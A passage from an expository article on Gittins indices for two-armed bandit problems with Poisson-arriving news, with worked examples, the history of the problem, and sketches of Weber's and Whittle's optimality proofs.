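# Gittins indices for two-armed bandits with Poisson news: ranking risky arms by payoff and speed of learning

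## The problem: two uncertain projects and news that arrives at random times

In a bandit problem, someone divides time among several options of unknown quality and learns about an option only by using it. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A hospital choosing between two treatments faces such a problem, as does a company choosing between two lines of research. *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki's survey of the economic literature, describes a trade-off between exploration (trying each arm to find the best one) and exploitation (using the arm currently believed to be best). For a large class of these problems, the solution is the Gittins index, a single number for each arm that combines its current expected payoff with the value of what can still be learned about it.

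A firm has two projects, A and B, and enough staff to run one of them at full strength. Each project is either good or bad, and the firm does not know which. A good project pays 10 per unit of time on average and a bad one pays nothing. The firm's belief p, the probability it assigns to a project being good, is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The expected payoff is therefore 3 per unit of time from A and 6 from B. Economists call B the myopic choice because it is the project with the highest current expected payoff, ignoring anything the firm might learn.

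The projects also differ in how often they pay. Payments arrive in lump sums at random times rather than as a steady flow, which would reveal a project's type at once. On average, a good A pays about 10 once per unit of time, and a good B pays about 100 once every ten units. A bad project never pays, so a single payment proves that a project is good.

Suppose the firm gives A a trial of three units of time. If A is good, the chance that it pays nothing during the trial is only 5%, so the firm will be nearly certain about A afterward. The firm would learn much less from three units on B, because a good B has a 74% chance of paying nothing in that time. If A disappoints, the firm can still turn to B, which will be exactly as promising as before. During the trial the firm gives up 3 per unit of time in expected payoff, in exchange for some chance of moving from a project worth 6 to one worth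 10. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how patient the firm is, how fast the news comes and how beliefs respond to it.

### Patience and random arrivals

The discount rate r measures how impatient the firm is. A payoff that arrives after a time t counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. The firm's rate is r = 0.1, so a payment ten units of time away counts for 37% of the same payment today. If the unit is a year, this is roughly a 10% interest rate. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, multiply the discounted total by r, so a project that pays 10 per unit of time for ever is worth exactly 10.

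Discounting at rate r = 0.1 is equivalent to not discounting but facing a 0.1 chance per unit of time that the problem ends. The firm then has ten units of time left on average. A good A will typically pay within the first unit, but the average wait for a good B's first payment is also ten units.

The payments follow a Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur at random but at a constant average rate. The arrival rate λ is the expected number of events per unit of time while the arm is in use. In any very short interval dt, an event occurs with probability λ dt, whatever has happened before. If a longer time t is divided into n short pieces, each piece passes without an event with probability about 1 − λt/n, and all n do with probability about (1 − λt/n)^n. As n grows, this tends to e^(−λt), the probability of no event in time t. The average wait for the first event is 1/λ.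 A good A has λ = 1, and a good B has λ = 0.1.

The analysis relies heavily on two assumptions. First, an arm produces news only while the firm is using it. If the firm gives A half its time, payments from a good A arrive at half the rate, and if it gives A no time, its belief about A does not change. Second, A and B are independent, so work on A yields no evidence about B.

### How beliefs move

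Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes what the firm should believe as time passes. Suppose it works on A for a short interval dt and no payment comes. A good project would have produced this silence with probability 1 − λ dt, and a bad project with probability 1. The new belief is therefore

p + dp = p(1 − λ dt) / [1 − p + p(1 − λ dt)],

which simplifies, for very small dt, to dp = −λp(1 − p) dt. As long as nothing happens the belief slides down at rate λp(1 − p).

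The odds p/(1 − p) are easier to handle than the belief p itself. Each short interval without an event multiplies the odds by 1 − λ dt, so after a time t without an event they are e^(−λt) times their starting value. A's odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and fall to 0.16 after one unit of time without a payment, which corresponds to a belief of 0.136. B's odds start at 1.5 and fall to 1.36 over the same time, a belief of 0.576. B's odds take ten units of time without a payment to fall by the same factor as A's do in one.

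When a payment does come, the belief jumps to 1 and stays there. The firm has nothing more to learn about that project.

On average, the firm's belief p does not change. In a short interval dt, the firm sees a payment with probability pλ dt, and its belief then rises by 1 − p. The expected rise, λp(1 − p) dt, exactly offsets the fall in belief when no payment arrives. If the firm expects to believe tomorrow what it believes today, what does it gain by learning?

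The firm gains from trying A because it can act differently afterwards. Suppose it gives A exactly one unit of time. With probability 0.19 a payment comes, and the firm has a project worth 10 per unit of time. With probability 0.81 no payment comes, A is now worth only 1.36, and the firm goes back to B, which is worth 6. Its expected payoff from then on is 0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 6, or about 6.8, compared with 6 without the trial. The firm therefore gives up 3 once and raises its expected payoff by nearly 0.8 in every later unit of time. A firm that cares only about the next unit should refuse the trial, but refusing looks much less sensible at a discount rate of 0.1.

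This still doesn't prove that the firm should start with A, because the calculation treats B as a fixed 6. The firm would also learn about B while working on it, and could switch to A if B disappointed. To choose properly, the firm has to value all these options together.

### Good news, bad news and news that proves nothing

The payments from A and B are conclusive good news. They are good news because a good arm produces them more often than a bad one, and conclusive because only a good arm can produce them. Keller and colleagues give the example of a new drug that is either highly effective or useless, so the first cure shows that it is effective.

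Most evidence is weaker than this. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010), a bad arm also produces successes, but less often. Write λ1 for the arrival rate on a good arm and λ0 for the rate on a bad one. A success then raises the belief that the arm is good from p to λ1p/[pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0], which is below 1 whenever λ0 is above zero. The size of the increase depends on the starting belief. With λ1 = 1 and λ0 = 0.25, one success raises a belief of 0.3 to 0.63, but a belief of 0.9 only to 0.97. The share of time the firm gives to the arm doesn't affect the size of the increase, though it does affect how soon a success is likely.

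Events can also be bad news, as when a machine breaks down. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, cite the lithium-ion batteries that airplane manufacturers wanted to use in place of heavier nickel-cadmium ones. After a series of incidents on Boeing's 787, in which these batteries were the suspected cause of fires, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. Here silence is encouraging. If only a bad arm can break down, and does so at rate λ, each uneventful interval raises the belief by λp(1 − p) dt, and the first breakdown sends it to 0. (The breakdown paper tracks the probability that the machine is bad, so the signs in its formulas are the other way round.)

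One formula covers every case. After n events in a time t of use,

odds = starting odds × (λ1/λ0)^n × e^(−(λ1 − λ0)t).

With good news, λ1 is larger than λ0, so events raise the odds and silence lowers them. With bad news, λ0 is larger and the effects reverse. News is conclusive when one of the rates is zero. The table applies the formula to an arm that starts at p = 0.3.

| Kind of news | Rate if good (λ1) | Rate if bad (λ0) | Belief after one unit of time with no event | Belief just after an event at p = 0.3 |
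|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive good news | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Inconclusive good news | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Conclusive bad news | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Inconclusive bad news | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The formula also shows that the decision-maker needs to remember only the time spent on each arm and the number of events it produced. The timing and order of the events don't matter. One can therefore track either the belief or this record. Most of the literature tracks the belief, but *A new approach to Poissonian two-armed bandit problem* (Kolnogorov, 2019) uses the record.

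### Where the model came from

William R. Thompson raised the general problem in 1933 in a *Biometrika* article about medical trials, where it seems cruel to keep assigning patients blindly while one treatment is visibly doing better. The name "two-armed bandit" dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how mice and then people learn, had their human subjects play a machine with two levers.

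Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem its modern form. A player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, wins a dollar for every head, and must choose which coin to toss each time. Robbins did not know the best rule, but showed that some rules do better than others. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents per toss compared with someone who knows the better coin. Keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails limits the long-run loss to about 17 cents per toss. Under a third rule, the player mostly tosses the coin with the better average so far but returns to each coin less and less often, and the loss per toss approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

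Robbins's player does not discount, so it is always worth going back to check an arm. With discounting, the best policy can involve giving up on an arm for good, and sometimes that arm was a good one. The economist Michael Rothschild made this point about prices in 1974. His monopolist does not know the demand for its product and can learn about it only by charging different prices. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit. Rothschild found that a seller who experiments optimally may never learn the true demand. Keller and Rady (2010) credit his paper with the first use of bandits in economics.

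The Poisson version came from the Soviet Union. According to Donchev (1999), in *Exact Solution of the Bellman Equation*, Isaac Sonin stated it in 1976, and he and Ernst Presman studied it in detail in a book whose English edition appeared in 1990. Presman (1990), in *Poisson version of the two-armed bandit problem with discounting*, treated the discounted case. Economists took it up some years later. Keller and colleagues, who wanted a simple model of several people learning from one another, remarked that the version with conclusive good news had received little attention until then. Their decision-makers choose between one risky arm of unknown type and a safe arm that pays a known constant amount, whereas the firm with projects A and B has two risky arms.

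Presman and Sonin also studied two uncertain arms. In their symmetric problem, as Donchev presents it, exactly one arm has the high arrival rate, and the controller does not know which. The optimal policy is myopic, meaning that the controller always uses the arm more likely to be the better one. The reason is easiest to see when the worse arm produces nothing. The arm with the higher expected payoff is then also the one more likely to produce an event, which would reveal that it is the better arm, so there is no conflict between earning and learning. There is a conflict with A and B, because B has the higher expected payoff but the firm learns faster about A.

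## The Gittins index and why the highest one should be chosen

In principle, the firm could choose between A and B by dynamic programming, the standard method. This assigns a value to each pair of beliefs, one about A and one about B. The value is the most the firm can expect to earn if it picks a project now, collects the payoff, and continues from whatever pair of beliefs comes next. These values depend on one another, and their number grows exponentially with the number of projects. Ten projects with a hundred possible beliefs about each give 10^20 combinations.

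Many people suspected that the bandit problem had no shortcut. *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations* (Wang, 2023) repeats a joke by the mathematician Peter Whittle that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* (Weber) retells another of Whittle's stories, in which a well-known colleague hears that someone has solved the problem and answers that it is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

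John Gittins solved this problem by showing that the firm can assess each arm on its own and then compare the results. *Lévy Bandits Under Poissonian Decision Times* (Pérez and Yamazaki, 2023) describes this as turning one problem in J dimensions into J problems in one dimension. For the ten projects, the firm then needs a thousand values instead of 10^20.

### One uncertain arm against a fixed payment

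The idea is easiest to see when time is divided into periods. A payoff t periods away is multiplied by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. The firm's discount rate of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 0.905, rounded here to 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple. A payment of 1 in every period forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Take an arm much like A, except that a single trial settles everything. With probability 0.3 the arm pays 10 in every period, and with probability 0.7 it never pays. The alternative is a safe arm that pays s in every period, so using the safe arm for ever is worth 10s. If the firm tries the risky arm first, it expects 3 in the first period. Should a payment come, the firm keeps the arm, and the later payments are worth 90 today. Otherwise it turns to the safe arm, whose later payments are worth 9s. The total is

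3 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 9s = 30 + 6.3s.

If s = 6, the trial is worth 67.8 and the safe arm 60, so the firm should try the risky arm. If s = 9, the trial is worth 86.7 and the safe arm 90, so the firm should choose the safe arm. The two values are equal when 10s = 30 + 6.3s, which gives s = 30/3.7, or about 8.11. This is the risky arm's Gittins index: the safe payoff that leaves the firm indifferent between taking it forever and using the risky arm with the option to quit later. Whittle thought of the safe payoff as a retirement payment. The risky arm's expected payoff is 3, so its information premium is 8.11 − 3 = 5.11.

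The firm never needs to return to the risky arm after it quits. Weber points out that the firm learns nothing about the arm while it collects the safe payoff, so its reason for quitting still holds.

If the arm pays h with probability p, the same calculation gives an index of ph/(1 − β(1 − p)). For a firm that cares only about the present period, β = 0 and the index is the expected payoff, 3. As β approaches 1, the index approaches 10, because a very patient firm gives little weight to what it might lose during the trial. Against a safe payoff of 6, the trial is worthwhile if β is above 0.71.

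Patience matters even more when news is slow to arrive. Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, describes a company that earns 10 a year from a product. It can put the whole profit into development for five years, after which the yearly profit has a 50% chance of rising to 11 and otherwise returns to 10. Development is worth β^5 × 10.5/(1 − β), while carrying on as before is worth 10/(1 − β). The company should invest only if β^5 is above 10/10.5, which means discounting the future by less than 1% a year.

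### The index as payoff per unit of time

Gittins's own definition looks different. It is the highest ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted time that the arm can yield under any stopping rule:

G(x) = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[Σ β^t m(x_t)] / E[Σ β^t], with both sums running from t = 0 to τ − 1.

Here x is the arm's current state (for the firm's projects, the belief p), x_t is its state after t periods of use, and m(x_t) is the expected payoff in that state. τ is a stopping rule, which decides when to quit based only on what has already happened, and "sup" means the highest value that any such rule can reach. Weber illustrates the restriction with David Kendall's rhyme about toast, which recommends waiting until the toast starts to smoke, "then 7 seconds less". This is not a stopping rule, because the cook would need to know in advance when the smoke will start.

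The table applies the formula to the arm that one trial settles.

| Stopping rule | Expected discounted payoff | Expected discounted time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit after one period | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Never quit | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Quit after one period if no payment came, otherwise never | 30 | 3.7 | 8.11 |

The firm collects as much under the last rule as it would by never quitting, but it spends far less time on the arm because it stays for long only if the arm pays. The ratio is again 8.11.

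Dividing by time makes sense because time spent on one arm delays the payoffs from the others. Suppose, similar to a scheduling example of Weber's, that one job pays 5 after one period and another pays 8 after three. With β = 0.9, the longer job has the higher discounted payoff, 5.8 against 4.5. But the total is 9.7 if the short job goes first and 9.1 if the long one does. The index is 4.5 for the short job and 2.2 for the long one, so it ranks them in the right order.

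The best stopping rule can also involve playing the arm for more than one period. In an example of Singla's, an arm pays 1, 10, 1 and 1 in its first four periods and nothing after that, and β is one half. Stopping after one period gives a ratio of 1, stopping after two gives (1 + 5)/(1 + 0.5) = 4, and stopping after three gives about 3.6. The index is therefore 4, even though the arm's current payoff is only 1.

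### Why the definitions agree

Imagine that a casino charges c for every period on the arm and lets the player leave at any time. A player who follows the stopping rule τ has an expected profit of

E[discounted payoff until τ] − c × E[discounted time until τ].

This is positive exactly when the ratio for τ is above c. If c is below the highest ratio, some rule makes a profit, and if c is above it, every rule makes a loss. When c equals the highest ratio, the best a player can do is break even. Weber calls this the fair charge, and Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe it as the threshold price still worth paying for further play.

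A player who could earn c per period on a safe arm gives up c in every period spent on the risky arm, which is equivalent to paying the casino c. The fair charge is therefore also the safe payoff that makes the player indifferent between the two arms. In the example, the profit under a charge c is (3 − c) + 0.3 × 9 × (10 − c) = 30 − 3.7c, which is zero at c ≈ 8.11.

Only one charge can have this property. Pérez and Yamazaki prove in a closely related model that the best attainable profit falls continuously and strictly as the charge rises. A player who must stay for at least one period loses at least the full increase in the charge.

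### What raises an index

An arm's index is never below its current expected payoff, since quitting after one period is always an option. The gap between the two depends on how much there is still to learn about the arm. Weber compares two drugs whose success rates are unknown, with every rate equally likely at the start and β = 0.9. The first has had two successes and three failures, the second six successes and seven failures. The second is more likely to cure the next patient (0.467 against 0.429), but the first has a slightly higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156), so the next patient should get the first. Its index is higher because it has been tried on only five patients rather than thirteen, which leaves more chance that its true success rate is well above the current estimate.

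Choosing the option that improves the firm's position most in the next step is simpler than using the index, but it can lead to the wrong choice. *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), gives an example. A person holds a prize of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes, one at a time, for 1 each, then keep the best single prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. Opening only box 1 brings an expected net gain of 1 and opening only box 2 a gain of 0.6, so the simpler rule opens box 1 first.

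The index of a box is the certain prize that would leave someone indifferent between taking it immediately and opening the box first. For box 1 it is 12, because a half chance of gaining 2 is just worth the cost of 1. For box 2 it is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is also worth 1. Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, gives an expected payoff of 11.4. The reverse order gives 11.3. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

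### The theorem and its assumptions

Gittins and David Jones presented the result at a statistics meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Gittins gave a fuller account in 1979. According to the theorem, a decision-maker who always uses an arm with the highest current index obtains the greatest possible expected discounted payoff. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The arms are independent, as A and B are.
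- An arm that is not in use stays frozen. Its state does not change, and it pays nothing.
- The decision-maker has one unit of effort, which goes to exactly one arm in each period, and can switch arms at no cost.
- Discounting is geometric, with the same β for every arm, and there is no last period.
- An arm's current state contains everything relevant to its future, and its payoffs are bounded.

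The firm's projects fit this description, and the state of each project is the belief about it. If a condition fails, the project with the highest index may no longer be the right choice.

Scully and Terenin state a stronger form of the theorem, that a policy is optimal if and only if it always uses an arm with the highest index. When two arms tie for the highest index, either will do. The firm calculates each project's index without reference to the others, so a new project C can take first place but can't reverse the order of A and B.

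### Weber's proof

Weber lists about twenty papers that reproved or extended the theorem after Gittins. Weber's own proof, in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992), needs little more than the casino argument.

Suppose a casino charges a gambler for each period spent playing an arm. At the start, it sets each arm's charge equal to the arm's index. If the index later falls below the charge, the casino lowers the charge to the new index, so that the gambler is just willing to continue. It never raises a charge, so an arm's prevailing charge is the lowest index the arm has had so far.

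In Singla's example, an arm that pays 1, 10, 1, 1 and then nothing has indices 4, 10, 1, 1 and 0, and prevailing charges 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0. With β = 1/2, the discounted payoffs add up to 1 + 5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 6.375, and the discounted charges also add up to 4 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 6.375.

The gambler breaks even here for a general reason. Each time the casino lowers the charge, a new phase begins. The charge stays constant within a phase and equals the arm's index at the start of it, so by the definition of a fair charge, no stopping rule yields an expected profit. A gambler who stays until the phase ends breaks even on average. One who quits earlier, while the index is above the charge, gives up an arm that is still profitable at that charge and so loses on average.

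The gambler can't do better by moving back and forth between arms. After an absence of d periods, everything the arm yields from then on is worth β^d times what it would have been. On average, this is the same as staying with probability β^d and otherwise quitting for good, and no mixture of stopping rules does better than the best single rule. This step uses most of the theorem's assumptions. Unused arms are frozen, so the arm is as the gambler left it. The arms are independent, so events on other arms don't affect it. Discounting is geometric, so all the arm's later payoffs shrink in the same proportion. The expected payoff under any policy is therefore at most the expected charges.

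A gambler who always uses the arm with the highest index breaks even because they never leave an arm in the middle of a phase. The indices of the other arms don't change while they are unused, so the arm in use still has the highest index as long as its index stays at or above its level at the start of the phase.

It remains to compare the charges that different policies incur. Suppose someone had written down in advance what each arm will do on each use. Each arm then has a fixed list of prevailing charges that never rises, and the gambler can only choose the order in which to work through the lists. Weber gives the example of one arm with the charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another with 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Because early payments count for more, the discounted total is greatest when the large charges come first:

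20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2.

The charges in each list never increase, so the gambler gets this order by always taking the larger of the two next charges. Using the arm with the highest index does this.

Always choosing the arm with the highest index is therefore optimal. Any policy's payoff is at most the charges it incurs, and no policy incurs higher charges than the highest-index policy, whose payoff equals its charges.

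An example with a safe arm that pays 6 and a risky arm whose value is known after one trial illustrates the argument. The highest-index policy starts with the risky arm, at a charge of 8.11. If the arm pays, its index rises to 10 but the charge stays at 8.11 for ever. If it doesn't, the firm moves to the safe arm at a charge of 6. The expected charges are 8.11 × 3.7 + 0.7 × 9 × 6 = 67.8, the same as the expected payoff found earlier. If the firm always uses the safe arm, its total charges and its payoff are both only 60.

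### What Whittle's proof adds

Weber's argument identifies the best policy but gives the value of the whole collection of arms less directly than Whittle's 1980 proof, which lets the decision-maker retire from all the arms at once in return for a lump sum M. For a single arm, as Wang shows in a more general setting, one more unit of M adds E[β^σ] to the value of the problem, where σ is the time at which the decision-maker would retire, so the extra unit adds little if retirement would come late or never.

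With several arms, the decision-maker retires only after giving up on every arm. The total time until retirement is the sum of the times spent on each arm. Because the arms are independent, the expected discount factor at retirement is the product of the expected factors for the individual arms. Whittle could therefore build the value of the whole problem from one-arm problems, and then check that using the arm with the highest index attains it.

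For the arm that one trial settles, an index of 8.11 per period corresponds to a lump sum M of 81.1. If the decision-maker can retire with that sum, the problem is worth 81.1. If M is smaller, the decision-maker tries the arm and retires one period later if the trial fails, so the expected discount factor on M is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Reducing M from 81.1 to zero therefore lowers the value by 0.63 × 81.1, to 30, which is the value of the arm on its own. With two independent arms of this kind, the factor is 0.63², or 0.397, and the pair is worth 48.9. Three such arms are worth 60.8.

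The successive arms add 30, 18.9 and 11.9 to the optimal value. This decline follows from a result Weber proved in 1992, that the optimal value is a submodular function of the set of available projects, which means that a new project adds less when there are already more to choose from.

### Continuous time

News about A and B can come at any moment, so the firm needs the theorem without periods. The definition carries over easily. Integrals replace the sums and e^(−rt) replaces β^t:

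G(x) = sup over τ > 0 of E[∫ e^(−rt) m(x_t) dt] / E[∫ e^(−rt) dt], with both integrals running from 0 to τ.

The policy is harder to define in continuous time. Suppose two arms have the same index and each index falls as the arm is used. If time is divided into periods, the firm alternates between the arms. As the periods get shorter, it switches faster, and in the limit it works on both at once. Mandelbaum (1987), in *Continuous Multi-Armed Bandits and Multiparameter Processes*, concluded that a continuous-time model must allow simultaneous use of several arms. A policy then specifies the total time T_i(t) that each arm i has received by time t, and these totals must add up to t because the firm has one unit of effort to divide.

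Karatzas (1984), in *Gittins Indices in the Dynamic Allocation Problem for Diffusion Processes*, had already proved the theorem for arms whose states move continuously and at random, and called the optimal policy "play-the-leader". Mandelbaum and Vanderbei (1993), in *Brownian Bandits*, stated that a policy is optimal if each arm accumulates time only while its index is the highest or tied for the highest. They also expressed the value of the problem as the expected discounted total, over time, of the highest prevailing charge. Weber's casino argument thus also works in continuous time, with the lowest index so far again serving as the charge.

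Continuous time can also make the index easier to calculate. Mandelbaum and Vanderbei find that if the state follows Brownian motion (a continuous random walk with no drift) and the payoff rises with the state, the index at x is a weighted average of the payoffs at states above x, with weights that decline exponentially with distance from x. States below x don't affect the index, because the best stopping rule is to quit as soon as the state falls below x.

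Beliefs about A and B are not of this kind, because they jump when a payment arrives. Kaspi and Mandelbaum (1998), in *Multi-armed bandits in discrete and continuous time*, analyzed both kinds of time together and showed, with an argument resembling Weber's, that choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal in each. Eplett (1986) found conditions under which the indices and optimal payoffs of a discrete-time model converge to those of the continuous-time model as the periods get shorter.

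Pérez and Yamazaki studied a case in between, where the state changes continuously but the decision-maker can switch arms only at random moments that follow a Poisson process. As these moments become more frequent, the index approaches the continuous-time one. As they become rarer, it approaches the payoff attached to the present decision alone, because an option to switch far in the future is worth almost nothing today.

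### Which assumptions later proofs relax

The theorem holds without some of its original assumptions. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem*, gave an elementary proof for arms with finitely many states, where each use can last a random length of time. El Karoui and Karatzas, in *Dynamic Allocation Problems in Continuous Time*, allowed an arm's payoff to depend on its whole history rather than only on its current state.

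Independence is a more substantial assumption, and Wang weakened it in discrete time. He built on a 1997 continuous-time result that one particular index policy is optimal, and showed that every index policy is. He allowed the arms to depend on a shared history, provided that they are independent once the decision-maker knows that history. For example, two drugs might both work better in younger patients. The index still gives the right choice if the doctor knows the patients' ages and, given those ages, one drug's results are no evidence about the other. The condition doesn't cover an unknown common cause that the doctor could learn about by trying either drug. Wang also proved that replacing an arm's random payoffs with its prevailing charges changes neither the optimal policy nor its value, so this part of Weber's argument doesn't need full independence either.

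Scully and Terenin include problems without discounting, such as the boxes, provided that each arm is certain to reach an end state and has a finite expected total payoff. But they describe the optimality theorem as rather fragile, and for some harder problems they recommend the index only as a good rule of thumb.

They also regard calculation as a serious obstacle. Fast algorithms exist for arms with finitely many states, but computing the index is in general an open problem when the state is continuous. A and B are in the difficult class because a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. But Poisson news changes beliefs in such a regular way that the firm can often write the index as a formula.

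## Calculating the index of an arm with Poisson news

The firm can calculate the index of an arm with Poisson news in four steps.

1. Write down the expected payoff per unit of time of a good arm, m1, and of a bad arm, m0, and the current belief p.
2. Write down the discount rate r and the arrival rates of news, λ1 on a good arm and λ0 on a bad one, all in the same unit of time.
3. Work out the learning parameter μ from r, λ1 and λ0. It measures how slowly the firm learns relative to its impatience, so a lower μ means faster learning. If a single event reveals the arm's type, μ = r/λ, where λ is the arrival rate of that event.
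4. Insert everything in the formula

G(p) = [(1 + μ)·p·m1 + μ·(1 − p)·m0] / (μ + p).

For project A, m1 = 10, m0 = 0, p = 0.3, r = 0.1 and λ = 1, so μ = 0.1 and the index is 1.1 × 0.3 × 10/0.4 = 8.25. For project B, p = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, so μ = 1 and the index is 2 × 0.6 × 10/1.6 = 7.5. The firm should start with A.

The formula is a weighted average of m1 and m0. It differs from the expected payoff, which has weights p and 1 − p, in that it multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 1 + 1/μ. For A, this factor is 11, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 4.7. These odds correspond to a belief of 0.825, at which A's expected payoff would be 8.25.

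The factor comes from Gittins's definition of the index as the highest ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted time. News lets the firm stay longer with a good arm than with a bad one, so good arms take up a larger share of the discounted time than their probability. Finding μ therefore requires calculating how much more discounted time the firm spends on a good arm than on a bad one.

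### Conclusive good news: a short trial

Suppose that only a good arm produces events, at rate λ. After an event, the firm knows the arm is good and never quits. Before an event, its belief depends only on how long it has used the arm, so it only has to choose the length T of the trial, after which it gives up if no event has occurred.

A bad arm is used for exactly T, which is worth (1 − e^(−rT))/r in discounted time. A good arm is also used until T, and after T with probability 1 − e^(−λT), so its total expected discounted time is (1 − e^(−(r+λ)T))/r. The table shows the implications for A.

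| Length of trial | Discounted time if A is good | Discounted time if A is bad | Ratio of payoff to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 8.18 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 0.95 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 2.59 | 6.14 |
| For ever | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Shorter trials give higher ratios because, until a payment comes, A looks worse than it did at the start, and staying with it lowers the average. The best ratio is therefore the limit as T shrinks to zero. During a very short trial of length ε, a bad arm takes up ε of discounted time. A good arm takes up the same ε, plus a chance λε of being used forever, which adds 1/r of discounted time, for a total of ε(1 + λ/r). A good arm therefore gets 1 + λ/r times as much time as a bad one. Setting 1 + λ/r equal to 1 + 1/μ gives μ = r/λ.

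If the firm is choosing between A and a safe payoff of 6, it keeps using A past the first instant, until A's index falls to 6, which happens at a belief of 0.12. Starting from a belief of 0.3, this takes 1.15 units of time without a payment. If A is good, there is a 32% chance that the firm gives it up before the first payment. Keller and colleagues find the same cutoff belief by dynamic programming.

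### Conclusive bad news: use until the first breakdown

Now suppose only a bad arm produces events, again at rate λ. The belief that the arm is good rises while nothing happens, so an arm worth using at the start remains worth using until the first breakdown, when the firm quits.

A good arm then stays in use for ever, for a discounted time of 1/r. A bad arm stays in use until its first breakdown, for an expected discounted time of 1/(r + λ). The ratio of these times is (r + λ)/r, or 1 + λ/r, as before, and again μ = r/λ. Dropping bad arms after bad news therefore has the same effect on the index as keeping good arms after good news.

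The payoff m0 must include the cost of the breakdowns. In the single-user case of *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady compare a risky machine with a safe one that costs s per unit of time. A good risky machine costs nothing, and a bad one breaks down at rate λ at a cost of h each time. The total expected cost of using the risky machine until it breaks down and the safe one from then on is λ(rh + s)/(r + λ) times the probability that the risky machine is bad. The risky machine is worth trying if this cost is below s.

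With the parameters of their numerical example (r = 1, s = 2, h = 8 and λ = 1), the expected cost is 5 times the probability that the machine is bad, so the user should try the machine as long as that probability is below 0.4. A user who ignored learning would try it only below 0.25. The index formula also gives a cutoff of 0.4. At that cutoff the machine is good with probability 0.6, and with m1 = 0, m0 = −8 and μ = 1 the index is 0.4 × (−8)/1.6 = −2, which equals the payoff from the safe machine.

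### When both types of arm can reveal themselves

Some arms produce both kinds of conclusive news. A good drug might produce an unmistakable cure, and a bad one an unmistakable injury. Of the rates at which the two kinds of news arrive, only the larger affects the index.

Suppose that cures arrive at rate 1 if the drug is good and injuries at rate 0.4 if it is bad. Since cures are more frequent, the belief that the drug is good still falls when nothing happens, and the best rule is still a very short trial, of length ε. An injury during the trial makes the doctor stop slightly early. Both the chance of an injury and the time saved are proportional to ε, so the effect is proportional to ε² and vanishes as ε goes to 0.

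If injuries arrive at rate 3 instead, the absence of news is encouraging and the doctor continues until an injury occurs. A cure then doesn't change the decision, because the doctor would have continued the treatment anyway. In general, μ is r divided by the larger of the two rates.

Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, prove this as part of their Proposition 1. Their argument starts with the balanced case, in which both kinds of news arrive at the same rate λ. Silence then tells the agent nothing and the belief stays where it is. If it is right to use the risky arm now, it is right to use it until news comes. With m0 = 0, doing so is worth

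p·m1 + (1 − p)·s·λ/(r + λ),

because the agent moves to the safe arm when bad news comes, and λ/(r + λ) is the expected discount factor at that moment. Setting this equal to s gives the cutoff belief. For A and a safe payoff of 6, it is again 0.12.

Lizzeri and colleagues then slow down the bad news. This can't make the risky arm more attractive, so the cutoff cannot fall. It cannot rise either, because the chance of good news alone makes a short trial worthwhile at any belief above 0.12. A similar argument applies when good news is slower.

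The slower kind of news still raises the value of the whole problem when the belief about A is 0.5 and the safe payoff is 6, because the firm intends to use A for some time and an early breakdown would save it from wasting part of that time. But the news doesn't change the belief at which the firm gives up. By contrast, the rates of two kinds of good news add. If a good arm produces one kind of breakthrough at rate 1 and another at rate 0.4, the first breakthrough of either kind arrives at rate 1.4, and μ = r/1.4.

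Proposition 1 also covers agents who can learn about one arm while using another. The agent has one unit of attention, and at least a share α of it must go to the arm in use. The standard bandit problem is the case α = 1. The cutoff, in the present notation and with m0 = 0, is

s·[r + λ(1 − α)] / [(r + λ)·m1 − λα·s].

For A and a safe payoff of 6, this gives a cutoff of 0.12 if α = 1, 0.45 if α = 0.5 and 0.6, the myopic cutoff, if α = 0. An agent who can learn just as well without using the arm has no reason to give up payoff to learn, so the premium in the index measures information that the agent can get only by using the arm.

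### Inconclusive good news

If bad arms also produce successes (λ1 > λ0 > 0), no single success proves that the arm is good, and the firm may come close to quitting many times. The short-trial argument then requires knowing how long the firm will stay after a success, which depends on later successes.

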